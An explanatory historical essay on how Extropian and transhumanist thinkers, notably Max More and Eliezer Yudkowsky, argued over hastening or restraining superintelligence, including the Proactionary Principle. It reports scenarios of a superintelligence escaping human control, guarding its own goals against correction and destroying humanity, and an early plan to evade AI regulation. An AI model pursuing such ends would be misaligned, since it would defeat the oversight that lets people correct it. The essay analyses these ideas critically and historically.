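# Extropians and transhumanists on hastening superintelligence or treating it with caution

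## Who were the Extropians, and how did they differ from other transhumanists?

The Extropians were a circle of transhumanists who gathered from 1988 around a Californian magazine, an institute and, above all, an internet mailing list. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in a 1957 book, but its modern meaning comes from the philosopher Max More, who led the Extropians. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* repeats his 1990 definition, that transhumanists seek the "continuation and acceleration" of the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. That definition made speed part of the idea from the start. More called his own version Extropianism, after "extropy", a word made up as the opposite of entropy.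 Extropianism added a commitment to open-ended progress and self-transformation and, at first, libertarian politics.

Extropians discussed many subjects, including smart drugs, private law, electronic money and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Some also discussed building minds greater than their own, and they disagreed about it early and at length.

### Superintelligence and the Singularity

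A superintelligence is a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who knew the Extropians well, included scientific creativity, practical wisdom and social skills among these fields in *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998). A machine that only calculates or plays chess better than people therefore does not qualify.

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument that a superintelligent machine would change everything in 1965. If a machine far surpassed any person at all intellectual activities, it would also surpass people at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make". Bostrom (2005),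 in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credits Good with the first clear statement of the idea. The argument doesn't establish how quickly machines would improve, since each round of redesign might take a day or a decade, and the gains might shrink with each round. It also doesn't establish what the machine would use its intelligence for. Much of the later quarrel was about these two questions.

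In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. "Shortly after," he wrote, "the human era will be ended." He called this the Singularity, a point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world very fast, usually by improving itself. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the metaphor in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about an approaching "singularity" in human history, though they meant accelerating technology in general rather than self-improving machines.

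Transhumanists never agreed on whether a Singularity was coming. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some found it likely and others thought a sudden change improbable. Extropians were also divided in a poll from February and March 2002, which the sociologist James Hughes reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). On average, respondents expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, while 21 per cent expected no such event, only steady acceleration. The question did not mention AI, and some of those who expected a breakthrough thought it would come from medicine or from nanotechnology (building things atom by atom).

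### The magazine, the Institute and the list

More, a Briton originally named Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. The Observer (1995) reported that he became the first person in Europe to sign up for cryonic suspension with the American firm Alcor. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate and met Tom Bell there, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow and coined "extropy" in January 1988. More chose his new surname to express his goal, which he told the journalist Ed Regis was "always to improve, never to be static".

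The two men published the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988, printing 50 copies, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. From the beginning, its subjects included machine intelligence, life extension, space travel and "uploading", the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996, with contributions from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the programmer Hal Finney.

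The Extropy Institute followed in 1992, according to both Bostrom and *Extropy Institute* (More 1997), a mission statement More posted to the list, although the Institute's later papers sometimes count from 1990 or even 1988. It was a small educational charity with a newsletter and a series of conferences. Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, held in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans. He did not seem troubled by the social consequences. Hughes quotes him as saying that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket", and that what counted in the long run was whatever remained. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer, gave the keynote in 1995, and Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology, gave it in 1997, when 165 people attended.

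Far more people encountered the Extropians by email. Their mailing list began in 1991, and More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, advertised it as one that "boils over with lively discussion and debate". Hughes reports that thousands subscribed over the following decade and that most of them never met another Extropian in person. Bostrom later judged the quality of such lists very uneven, but thought the best conversations were well ahead of anything in print. He names Finney, Alexander Chislenko, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg among the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Hanson was an economist who wanted betting markets on scientific questions, and Sandberg was then a neuroscience student in Sweden.

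Bostrom posted there, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who then wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In a September post, *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the list who had funded the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute at the start, how they had found volunteers, and when they had incorporated. He added that readers could surely guess why he wanted to know. By about 2003, the Extropy Institute was referring readers to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and to "the work of its fellow", Yudkowsky.

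Hughes argues that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, it required no collective action. That may describe many subscribers, but not the man in this exchange, who was asking how to set up a charity.

Hughes has better evidence on the group's politics. In the 2002 poll, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, more than 80 per cent were male and more than half were under 30. The figures are rough because people on the mailing list chose whether to respond, but they fit the other evidence about the Extropians, including their reading lists, which featured Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand.

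The Institute closed in 2006. Its president, the artist Natasha Vita-More, told members on 3 May in *ANNOUNCE* (2006) that the board had voted unanimously to close it because its mission was "essentially completed". She gave no other reason in the letter, but pointed to a strategic plan for the factors the board had weighed. She wrote that the next task was to promote the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for weighing the harm of restricting a technology as well as the technology's risks.

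### What the Extropian Principles imply about speed

More published the first version of the Extropian Principles in 1990 and kept revising them. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) described them to new subscribers as attitudes that Extropians shared "to various degrees". He deliberately endorsed no particular technology, so the Principles do not call for building a superintelligence, but they strongly favor faster progress in general.

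Version 2.6, from 1995, has five principles. One of them, "Boundless expansion", means endlessly seeking more intelligence and longer life, and removing any limits in the way, including political ones. Under this heading, More wrote that Extropians want to "sustain and quicken" the evolution of intelligence. He also argued that market prices encourage enough conservation and invention to prevent "any need for a brake on growth and progress". He was writing about an environmental brake, but a reader who accepted his argument would need a special reason to want a brake on AI.

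"Dynamic optimism" is the belief that things will go well if people act to make them go well. More distinguished it from faith, which he thought made people passive. Dynamic optimists support crucial research and try to keep up the pace of progress. In the same passage, he wrote that acceleration was leading, "in the eyes of some of us", to the Singularity, which he described as a horizon past which nobody can see accurately. This makes the Singularity an odd thing to be optimistic about, because if nobody can foresee life beyond the horizon, nobody can foresee that it will be good. More did not address this difficulty in the passage.

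The third principle with a bearing on speed is "spontaneous order": the idea, taken largely from Hayek, that free exchange coordinates people better than any plan. More wrote that no group of experts can understand and control a whole economy, and he looked forward to a society that had moved beyond democracy to a market of autonomous agents. On this view there is no body with either the knowledge or the right to decide when a technology should arrive. (The remaining two principles, self-transformation and intelligent technology, concern how Extropians should live and what tools they should use.)

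More dropped spontaneous order from the document within a few years. His mission statement of November 1997 still lists it, but in the next version, *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) replaced it with "open society", a term from the philosopher Karl Popper. He now favoured the rule of law, declined to commit to any one economic system, and said that Extropians could pursue their goals in many kinds of society, as long as they were neither theocratic nor authoritarian. Hughes attributes the change partly to outside criticism and the rise of less libertarian transhumanists in Europe, and partly to More's own growing maturity. However, Hughes dates the new version to 2000, while its copyright line reads 1998, so the European meetings of 1999 and 2000 that he mentions cannot have caused the change. Earlier attacks could have, such as those of the critic Paulina Borsook, who accused More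 of selfishness and elitism in an online debate in 1996.

The change mattered more in principle than in practice for the question of superintelligence. Someone who accepts the rule of law can at least ask whether a law should slow down a dangerous project. But More kept his scepticism of "coercive political solutions" and, almost word for word, his rejection of central control by experts.

The 1995, 1998 and 2003 versions of More's principles all favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but the same sentence adds that Extropians must not "stifle evolutionary advancement". The 1995 version contained little other caution, and in it More accused apocalyptic environmentalists of hallucinating catastrophe. The 1998 version dropped that accusation and the mention of the Singularity. More now wanted to avoid both complacency and recklessness, and to be "radical in intent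 but cautious in approach", though that phrase is about reforming society, not about machines. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) added a prologue, which first applied the word "dangers" to the new technological situation, after "opportunities" and "challenges". None of the three versions names a danger from artificial intelligence. The longer list of questions in the Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about the same year, does include one on the dangers of machine intelligence, but in a surviving copy that question, like many of the others, has no answer.

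A deeper problem is that the Principles treat risk as a private matter. More argues that people who experiment on themselves should judge the risks and accept the outcome, and that nobody may coerce them for their own good or for the "good of the whole". That rule is reasonable for someone trying a smart drug, but not for someone building a machine that could end the human era, because the builder would be putting everyone else at risk too. In 2003 More narrowed the ban on coercion so that it applied only "outside the realm of self-protection". This exception could be used to argue that people may restrain a dangerous AI project in self-defence, but he did not draw that conclusion in the document.

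Hughes found that members of the list sometimes raised the catastrophic consequences of new technology, and that others "generally waved off" the worry, saying the problems would be easy to fix or were worth accepting. He was not a neutral observer, because he wanted a more democratic transhumanism and thought the Extropians were in its way. His description fits the 1995 version of the Principles fairly well, but "generally" understates how much members argued about these dangers.

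### A second organisation

In early 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, or WTA. Pearce's cause was abolishing suffering in people and animals, a very different aim from anarcho-capitalism. Bostrom says transhumanists needed a general organisation for people "across the political spectrum", and a more mature and academically respectable one, free of the cultishness that critics saw in some of the earlier gatherings. The founders started a scholarly journal and wrote two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of questions and answers, on which more than fifty people commented. By 2005 the WTA had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

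Other transhumanists accepted a wider range of politics than the Extropians did, but still set limits. In a reply on the Extropians' own list, headed *Re: Rebuilding the Extropy FAQ*, Bostrom (2000) agreed that a transhumanist could be a socialist, a liberal democrat or a conservative. He argued that a fascist could not be one, because transhumanism grew out of humanism and puts so much weight on individual choice. In its FAQ, the Extropy Institute excluded socialists as well as fascists and theocrats, and said that Extropians generally preferred markets to government control.

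The Extropians and the WTA overlapped and were not hostile to each other. More helped to write the WTA's questions and answers, and he thanked Bostrom for comments on the 1998 Principles. Sandberg was active in both groups. The difference relevant to superintelligence was one of emphasis. In the same year that More asked for care without stifling progress, Bostrom listed the extinction of intelligent life among the things the future might hold, along with longer lives, space colonies and mind uploading. "The risks are as enormous as the potential benefits," he wrote. His example was a terrorist group with nanotechnology, not a hostile machine, and he opposed banning new technologies as firmly as any Extropian. In a 2001 postscript, he called planning to minimise such risks "a central concern".

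Both groups wanted the technologies and opposed general bans, and most of their members expected great changes within their own lifetimes. If Good was right, one of those technologies, superintelligence, would take over further invention from humans. Neither the Principles nor the WTA's broader membership settled whether people should hasten it, leave it to develop freely, or hold it back until it was safe.

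## Why did some on the extropians list want superintelligence soon, and who disagreed?

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the fullest case on the list for building a superintelligence quickly. In *Sites*, a post of 18 November, Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay, *Staring Into The Singularity*, and summarized its advice: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Over the next four years he offered three main reasons: people were dying every day, other technologies might destroy humanity first, and a sufficiently intelligent mind would find the right goals by itself. Robin Hanson and Max More doubted that a Singularity would come suddenly. Others on the list thought it might, and feared it.

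### The case for haste

Yudkowsky expected the change within thirty years. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a letter he shared with the list later that month, condensed the reasoning into six steps. Computers were doubling in power every 18 months. Once they could do research as well as people, they would take over the work of improving computers, and each doubling would speed up that work. The first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and so on. These intervals add up to three years, at which point computing power would go to infinity. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹², a gap that ordinary doubling would close in about 25 years, giving a date of roughly 2025.

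He did not take the sum literally, and told his correspondent that the argument was "totally implausible". It was too optimistic, because bacteria in a dish never outgrow the world, and too pessimistic, because bacteria can't think.

Yudkowsky (2000) gave the moral reason for speed most plainly in a later essay, *The Singularitarian Principles*. He reserved the word "Singularitarian", which had meant a believer in the Singularity, for people who work to bring one about. He pointed out that 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted to end death, poverty and cruelty permanently, not just reduce them. He argued that delay would leave humanity with the same choices, and that many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime. He added that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive.

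Yudkowsky also thought superintelligence was urgent because of the danger from nanotechnology. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named nanotechnology as the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, because he expected it to lead to a short and terrible war. He argued in the *Principles* that somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that of the two only "intelligence can have conscience". He thought the best hope of getting past the danger was a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gains each time. He wanted one by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

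Yudkowsky rejected the obvious alternative, slowing down nanotechnology, for several reasons, some of them inherited from the list's libertarian politics. He thought a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against one technology would make it easier to pass laws against the rest, including AI. He also expected transhumanists who feared nanotechnology and transhumanists who feared AI to waste their effort sabotaging one another. And he did not trust himself, or anyone else of merely human intelligence, to know which technologies humanity could do without. In the *Plan*, he also wanted his allies to oppose any regulation of AI and, if they lost, to evade it, by moving the project to Australia or China if necessary.

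In December 1996, critics on the list accused Yudkowsky of worshipping the Singularity and warned that the idea could make people passive. He replied that he wanted people to work, not wait, and that they should "make transhumans ASAP and they'll handle everything else". That would not help if the superintelligence turned out to be hostile, but the next day he explained why he trusted such beings, which he called Powers (a word from Vinge's fiction). He argued that a mind pursues most of its goals for the sake of other goals, as someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, and that an intelligent mind benefits from asking whether each goal is justified. People stop asking when they reach a goal that evolution or their upbringing gave them, but a Power would question those goals too, until it found one that justified itself. Such a goal would hold for every mind, just as a true explanation of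 consciousness would. He concluded that "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a self-justifying goal exists. If it doesn't, the questioning has no end point, and a Power might simply act on whatever goals it started with. Yudkowsky partly recognized this. He wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not care whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

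### Hanson and More on a sudden Singularity

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to learn from them. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) describes his attempt to hold a better one. He invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky, Eric Drexler, Nick Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky, to comment on Vernor Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. An open debate followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. In *Singularity discussion has begun*, Hanson (1998) asked everyone to state their claims clearly before arguing about them, and to offer evidence.

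Vinge's reply disappointed Hanson. Vinge reduced his idea to two claims: that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress after that would be harder to understand than progress before it. He thought a very rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, and the next most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never master complex software. But he did not make speed part of the concept, and Hanson complained that this left little to test. Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow the arrival of superhuman minds.

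Hanson argued that if faster thinking produces faster progress, history should show it. Yet human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and economic growth had barely changed over the past century while computers became vastly faster. He made a similar point against Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals. The number of people designing computers had grown a great deal without a matching fall in the doubling time, and nobody expected that hiring twice as many engineers next year would halve it. He also suspected that intelligence depended on many small insights rather than a few brilliant ones that a machine might find quickly. Another member, Damien Sullivan, observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This had produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason why it should turn into an explosion.

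Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the doubling story to illustrate feedback, not as a forecast. His real reason for expecting a Singularity was that he thought he could build one himself, given enough computing power and a very large project. That explains his confidence but was unlikely to persuade an economist. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about a sudden takeoff in a live debate in 2011.

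More accepted that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to "drastically superintelligent thinkers". He argued that a human-level mind running very fast would still have to wait for experimental results and rely on the cooperation of slower people. He expected rapid improvement from such minds, but no sudden break with the past.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised and tried to work out exactly when it would hold. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code gets more intelligence out of the same hardware. This process sustains itself if each gain makes possible another at least as large, but the program gets stuck if the gains shrink. He expected an AI to get stuck early on, when it could tune its code but not yet design a new architecture. Once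 it could design one, he thought, it would combine human understanding with a machine's speed and go straight past the human level.

He admitted that More could be right, since all people have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind tends to get stuck at that level. But he argued that people cannot rewire their own brains, so their limits are weak evidence about a mind that can. Even if an AI did stall at the human level, he thought it would get past it within ten years. They mainly disagreed about how much each improvement would help with the next, which nobody had measured in 1998.

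In 2025 More was still arguing against a single sudden break, in the essays *Putting Brakes on the Singularity* and *The Non-Singular Singularity*. Events up to late 2026 partly support his view. AI has advanced very quickly and increasingly contributes to its own development, but over months and years, not overnight. These events don't refute Yudkowsky, though, because he expected the jump to begin only when an AI could redesign itself without human help.

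### "Yudkowsky's AI (again)"

A thread under this heading in March 1999 discussed the other question, what a superintelligence would do. By then Yudkowsky was much gloomier. He gave humanity a 30 per cent chance at best, in a passage that a member called den Otter quoted and answered. He thought a seed AI would most likely arrive around 2020, but that a war fought with nanotechnology would most likely come before 2015. He expected that no human could become the first Power by uploading until about 2040. He therefore felt he could not be "picky about what kind of Singularity" he accepted.

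Den Otter preferred no Singularity to one that left him at the mercy of "posthuman Gods", and he believed a rational person would do almost anything to delay it until he could become a Power himself. In the meantime, he proposed moving to Mars to escape the war. When Michael Lorrey asked whom he would trust to go first, den Otter said nobody. Lorrey had suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and making them swear an oath of office, but den Otter replied that the most dangerous people would pass and that even a kind person might turn into a genocidal Power. He wanted a small group to pool its money and upload at the same time, so that no member got ahead of the others.

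Yudkowsky argued against this plan from its own assumptions. If Powers that began as machines would be hostile, he argued, Powers that began as people would be too. Only one person could win such a race, the odds against any given entrant were six billion to one, and everybody would try to sabotage everybody else. In his view, den Otter would do better to hope that AI Powers would be friendly. Yudkowsky wrote that people had the best chance of getting what they wanted "if you create an AI Power as fast as possible", "almost regardless" of how likely such Powers were to be hostile.

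In a reply to Lee Daniel Crocker, Yudkowsky considered whether the starting point would matter. He wrote that he and Crocker would do nothing irrevocable until they were intelligent enough to have reached "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". He weighed the danger that mature Powers might be sensitive to their initial conditions against the danger that a newly enhanced mind might run amok before it matured. The Second danger worried him more, which is why he preferred a machine. He said he would trust Elisson, the AI he hoped to build, above himself, because he could read its source code. That is a sensible reason to prefer a machine in the early stages. But if all minds end up with the same goals, a programmer can learn nothing from the code about how a mature Power will behave. If they don't, the choice of goals is the programmer's most important decision.

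Yudkowsky no longer claimed to know that the goals would be good. Later the same day, he said that whether the Powers would treat humanity well was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He still favoured speed because he thought this chance was ten times greater than that of all other happy endings combined.

Not everyone who wanted superintelligence soon shared his fears. Billy Brown thought humanity would probably survive nanotechnology even without a superintelligence. He also thought a superintelligence would be safe. If self-improvement was easy, the machine would soon move on to physics so exotic that it would have no use for people's atoms. If it was hard, many minds would advance together and none could dominate. Brown thought delay would only mean that more people died before the invention of "practical immortality". He did not explain why a machine with no use for people would avoid harming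 them before it reached that exotic physics.

Lyle Burkhead wanted to enhance human minds and let the process go at its own pace. Yudkowsky replied that he was "in a bigger hurry". He had explained during the 1998 debate that surgery to increase intelligence would have to begin in infancy, so its first results would be years away.

### Which premise carries the conclusion

These reasons fit together in a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligence turns out well if people build it at once, *q* the chance that it turns out well if they first spend some years making it safe, and *s* the chance that humanity survives those years. Building at once gives the better chance of a good outcome when *p* is greater than *s* × *q*.

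The daily deaths are a strong argument for speed only if delay makes the outcome no safer. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people die in a year, a little under 1 per cent of the six billion then alive. Even counting only those people, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would, on average, save more lives than it lost.

Yudkowsky believed that waiting would not improve the odds. In October 1999 a list member, Xiaoguang Li, summarised his argument and then objected that a Power would almost certainly find people insignificant. Yudkowsky accepted the summary and put humanity's chances at somewhere between 10 and 60 per cent. But he added that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in their way, "not because we mounted a heroic effort". On that view *q* equals *p*, and any danger during the wait, however small,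 makes haste the better choice. His conclusion depends on this premise, which also explains why he cheerfully answered "That's good enough for me!" the following January, when den Otter proposed assuming a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction.

If preparation does help, the case for waiting depends on how dangerous nanotechnology is. Suppose preparation raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 90 per cent. Waiting is then better if humanity's chance of surviving the wait is above about 56 per cent. Yudkowsky thought the chance was far lower, so by his figures haste would still have been better. But those figures were guesses, and 2015 passed without the war he expected. When den Otter asked where he had got another estimate, a 30 per cent chance of surviving if AI came first, Yudkowsky said he had pulled it "out of thin air".

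For a time, Yudkowsky took the argument even further. In the *Principles*, he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which people knew for certain that any superintelligence would exterminate them. He wrote that even this might be a goal for humanity to share, since dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

By 1998, Yudkowsky was becoming less certain about the Powers' ethics. In *Singularity Analysis*, he admitted that he had called them ethical without any idea what the word meant, and that "the ultimate good" might require breaking humanity up for its atoms. He still held that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and thought it 85 per cent likely that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals would be certain to win. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would keep goals that people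 had programmed into it, and warned that trying to program them was "incredibly dangerous" and that nobody should do it.

Arguing with den Otter pushed Yudkowsky towards trying to make a benevolent Power. Den Otter wanted to become a Power himself, by uploading, and keep his own motives. In September 1999 Yudkowsky argued that if an uploaded den Otter could keep any of his motives, programmers could use the same pattern to make "a reliably benevolent Power". He meant this as an objection to den Otter's preference for uploading, but it also gave programmers something to work on.

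In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, posted on 12 March, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that if all advanced minds converge on the same goals, nobody can do anything about it, but if they don't, it should be possible to build a mind that carries out its instructions "for lack of anything better to do". He called this mind the Sysop, after the system operator who runs a computer network. It would let everyone upload and enhance themselves, but stop them from harming one another.

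Den Otter had often objected that any mind must want to survive, and would therefore treat other minds as threats. Yudkowsky replied that a mind could want to survive without wanting to seize everything, and that one whose goal was to help people flourish would defeat its own purpose by destroying them. That answer works only if the builders get the goal right. Den Otter, still unsatisfied, called objective morality "wild speculation", doubted that a mind could keep changing for billions of years without going wrong, and suggested building several Sysops that would have to outvote one another. He was right to question objective morality, but his own plan to upload a small group was no safer.

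Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to build a superintelligence, not to warn against one. In a note added to the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would now develop the seed AI, instead of the open-source industry he had first imagined.

The next year, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky made safety a design problem. He asked whether creating a superhuman mind would benefit the world, and described the design features and mental architecture that would make such a mind benevolent. He used the name "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence designed to have goals that are good for people. He did not want to permanently specify one brand of altruism. In remarks he added to the *Principles* by April 2001, he said that a Friendly AI should reason about philosophy at least as well as people do, and that it might respect the choices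 of every sentient mind. He wrote that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

It had not yet made him patient, and the same revision still called for the Singularity "as fast as possible". He now believed that preparation could improve the odds, but he still believed in the deadline, so he concluded that the machine needed a better design but had to be finished just as soon.

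Yudkowsky's full break with his earlier view came later, though he is unsure of the year. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates it to when he understood the general idea of an optimisation process, something that steers the future towards a particular kind of outcome. Such a process can be very effective even if the outcome it aims for is not good. Greater intelligence would not correct its aim, because a mind that considers rewriting its goals can judge the change only by its present goals, so the change will usually look like a mistake. In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected a Power to question its goals until it found the right ones, but he now expected it to protect the goals it already had.

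By December 2004 Yudkowsky was writing that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences), and that he would have made the mistake even without the Extropians' constant questions on the subject. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he describes how admiration for intelligence led him to adopt "false happy beliefs" about it. On his website, he calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", including *Creating Friendly AI* and his calls for haste.

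Yudkowsky had dropped the premise that a sufficiently intelligent mind finds the right goals by itself, but he kept Good's premise that a machine able to improve itself could soon leave people far behind. That change alone turned the case for haste into a case for caution, because if a machine is much more powerful than its makers and keeps its goals, they may have no second chance to correct a mistake. More, who had never expected the sudden jump, had less reason to fear it. When the two men debated in January 2026, Yudkowsky was the one who wanted to hold superintelligence back.

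## What does the Proactionary Principle say, and would it allow limits on superintelligence?

Max More's Proactionary Principle is a rule for deciding whether to restrict a technology. Anyone who applies it presumes that people should be free to innovate, and considers the harm a restriction might do as well as the harm the technology might do. More wrote it in 2004 to replace the precautionary principle, under which a possible serious harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved cause and effect. He was thinking mainly of chemicals, crops and medicines. His rule would allow a limit on superintelligence only if the people who wanted one could show that the danger was both probable enough and severe.

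### The precautionary principle and More's case against it

Governments adopted a fairly weak form of the precautionary principle at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* covers only "threats of serious or irreversible damage". Governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such threats, but they may still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense.

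The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from a meeting in Wisconsin, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and does not make precautions depend on their cost. It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, More quotes both forms and adds a much stricter one, which he doesn't attribute to anyone. Under it, society would permit no new technology until science had proved it harmless. No technology could pass that test, so this version is the easiest to attack, but More considered every version inadequate.

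More made six objections to the precautionary principle. People who apply it imagine the worst case for a technology and assume that doing without it won't be disastrous. They neglect dangers that already kill people, such as infection and famine. They treat regulation as harmless, although it can lower living standards and so damage health. They overlook the benefits of technology and judge nature more leniently than industry, even though, as More noted, most of the dangerous chemicals people encounter are natural. They portray innovators as reckless and then make them prove that their products are safe. Finally, they stop activities in advance, which More compared to an injunction without a court, whereas the common law makes people pay for foreseeable injuries they cause. In a later list, More (2006) added that the precautionary principle prevents poorer countries from trading some environmental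 health for economic growth.

Several of these objections are to how activists use the precautionary principle, not to its wording. The Rio version, for example, already limits governments to cost-effective measures. The objection to worst-case thinking is also much weaker for superintelligence than for pesticides, because a planner can't sensibly ignore the worst case if it is human extinction.

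### From seven clauses to ten

The Proactionary Principle came out of the Extropy Institute's Vital Progress Summit of 2004, which Natasha Vita-More chaired. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, and Marvin Minsky supported the event. Some of them had thought hard about machine intelligence. But Max More's examples in version 1.0 of the principle are chlorine, pesticides, genetically modified crops, medical biotechnology and Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, and he did not mention AI.

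Version 1.0 has seven clauses, which in short are:

1. Freedom to innovate is valuable, so people who propose a restriction must prove the case for it.
2. Judge risks by the available science, not popular perception, and allow for common biases.
3. Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones.
4. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural risks, and count the benefits of technology in full.
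5. Estimate what people would lose by abandoning a technology, including the costs and risks of any substitute.
6. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and has a significant probability. Allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep the restriction in proportion to the harm.
7. When choosing among restrictions, put intelligent life before other species, human health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harm before temporary harm.

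More revised the text during 2005. The 29 July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), gives the number of component principles as nine but lists ten. On 8 November, More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, asked the Extropians' list for comments on an "almost-final" draft. By then he had merged two overlapping parts about priorities and added one about respecting people's different values.

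Most of the other additions concern procedure. Decision makers should disclose how they make forecasts, choose disinterested experts, appoint a devil's advocate and hear from everyone affected. They should consider all reasonable alternatives, including no action, use methods no more complex than necessary, and arrange to revisit the decision later. In 2004, Max More had addressed the opening paragraph to people considering restrictions. The new version also gives responsibilities to those who develop and deploy technologies. An AI company that accepted it would therefore have to examine its own plans as carefully as a regulator's.

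Two of the additions, an open process and considering the option of taking no action, were already in the Wingspread statement. In an essay comparing the two principles, Holbrook and Briggle argue that they are "not all that different" when it comes to making policy. Their procedures have become more alike, but More never changed his position on who bears the burden of proof. That burden matters most when the evidence is poor, as it is for superintelligence, which nobody has built, because whoever has to prove the case will then usually lose.

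In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)*, More added that any restriction should be as narrow as possible while still being effective, and that decision makers should revisit it soon enough to correct mistakes. The second addition matters for AI because a review is useless once a system has escaped control.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly reduced More's ten parts to five in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium. He argued that small tests miss a technology's worst effects, which often appear only when it is in wide use. Early motorists worried that their engines might blow up, but the greater harms were the pollution, crashes and long commutes that came with millions of cars. Kelly therefore wanted people to try new technologies immediately, keep testing them, compensate victims quickly, and find better uses for harmful technologies instead of banning them. This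 works for cars because a society can survive its mistakes with them, but it would work for superintelligence only if someone survived the first serious mistake and could learn from it.

### Would version 1.0 permit a halt?

Suppose a government proposes that nobody may build a superintelligence until researchers know how to make one safe. Under clause 1, the government has to prove its case. Clause 3 also counts against the halt, because ageing and disease are known to kill people, while extinction by AI is hypothetical. Clause 4 gives deaths from natural causes the same weight as deaths caused by a machine, and clause 5 counts the delay to cures against the halt. Clause 7 gives priority to immediate threats, which also counts against a halt, though less than it did in 2004, when superintelligence seemed further off.

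On the other side, no harm is more severe than extinction, so half of the test in clause 6 is easy to meet. There is no allowance for adaptation, because nobody would be left to adapt. A worldwide halt would be an extreme measure, but clause 6 only requires measures to be proportionate. Clause 7 puts human life first and gives priority to irreversible harm, and extinction is irreversible.

Whether the principle would allow limits on superintelligence depends on how strictly one reads "precedence" in clause 3. If proven threats must always come first, nobody could ever act against a new cause of extinction, however likely, because only the extinction itself would conclusively prove the threat. That probably isn't what More intended, since clause 6 would then have little effect. If proven threats merely deserve extra weight, the answer depends on whether the probability of disaster is "significant",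 and More gave no number.

Clause 7 has a similar problem. In it, More told decision makers to choose the measure with the highest "expectation value", which normally means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. But he told them to do this by giving priority to more certain threats over less certain ones, and to irreversible harms over temporary ones. Extinction by AI is uncertain and irreversible, so the two instructions conflict, and More didn't explain which should take priority.

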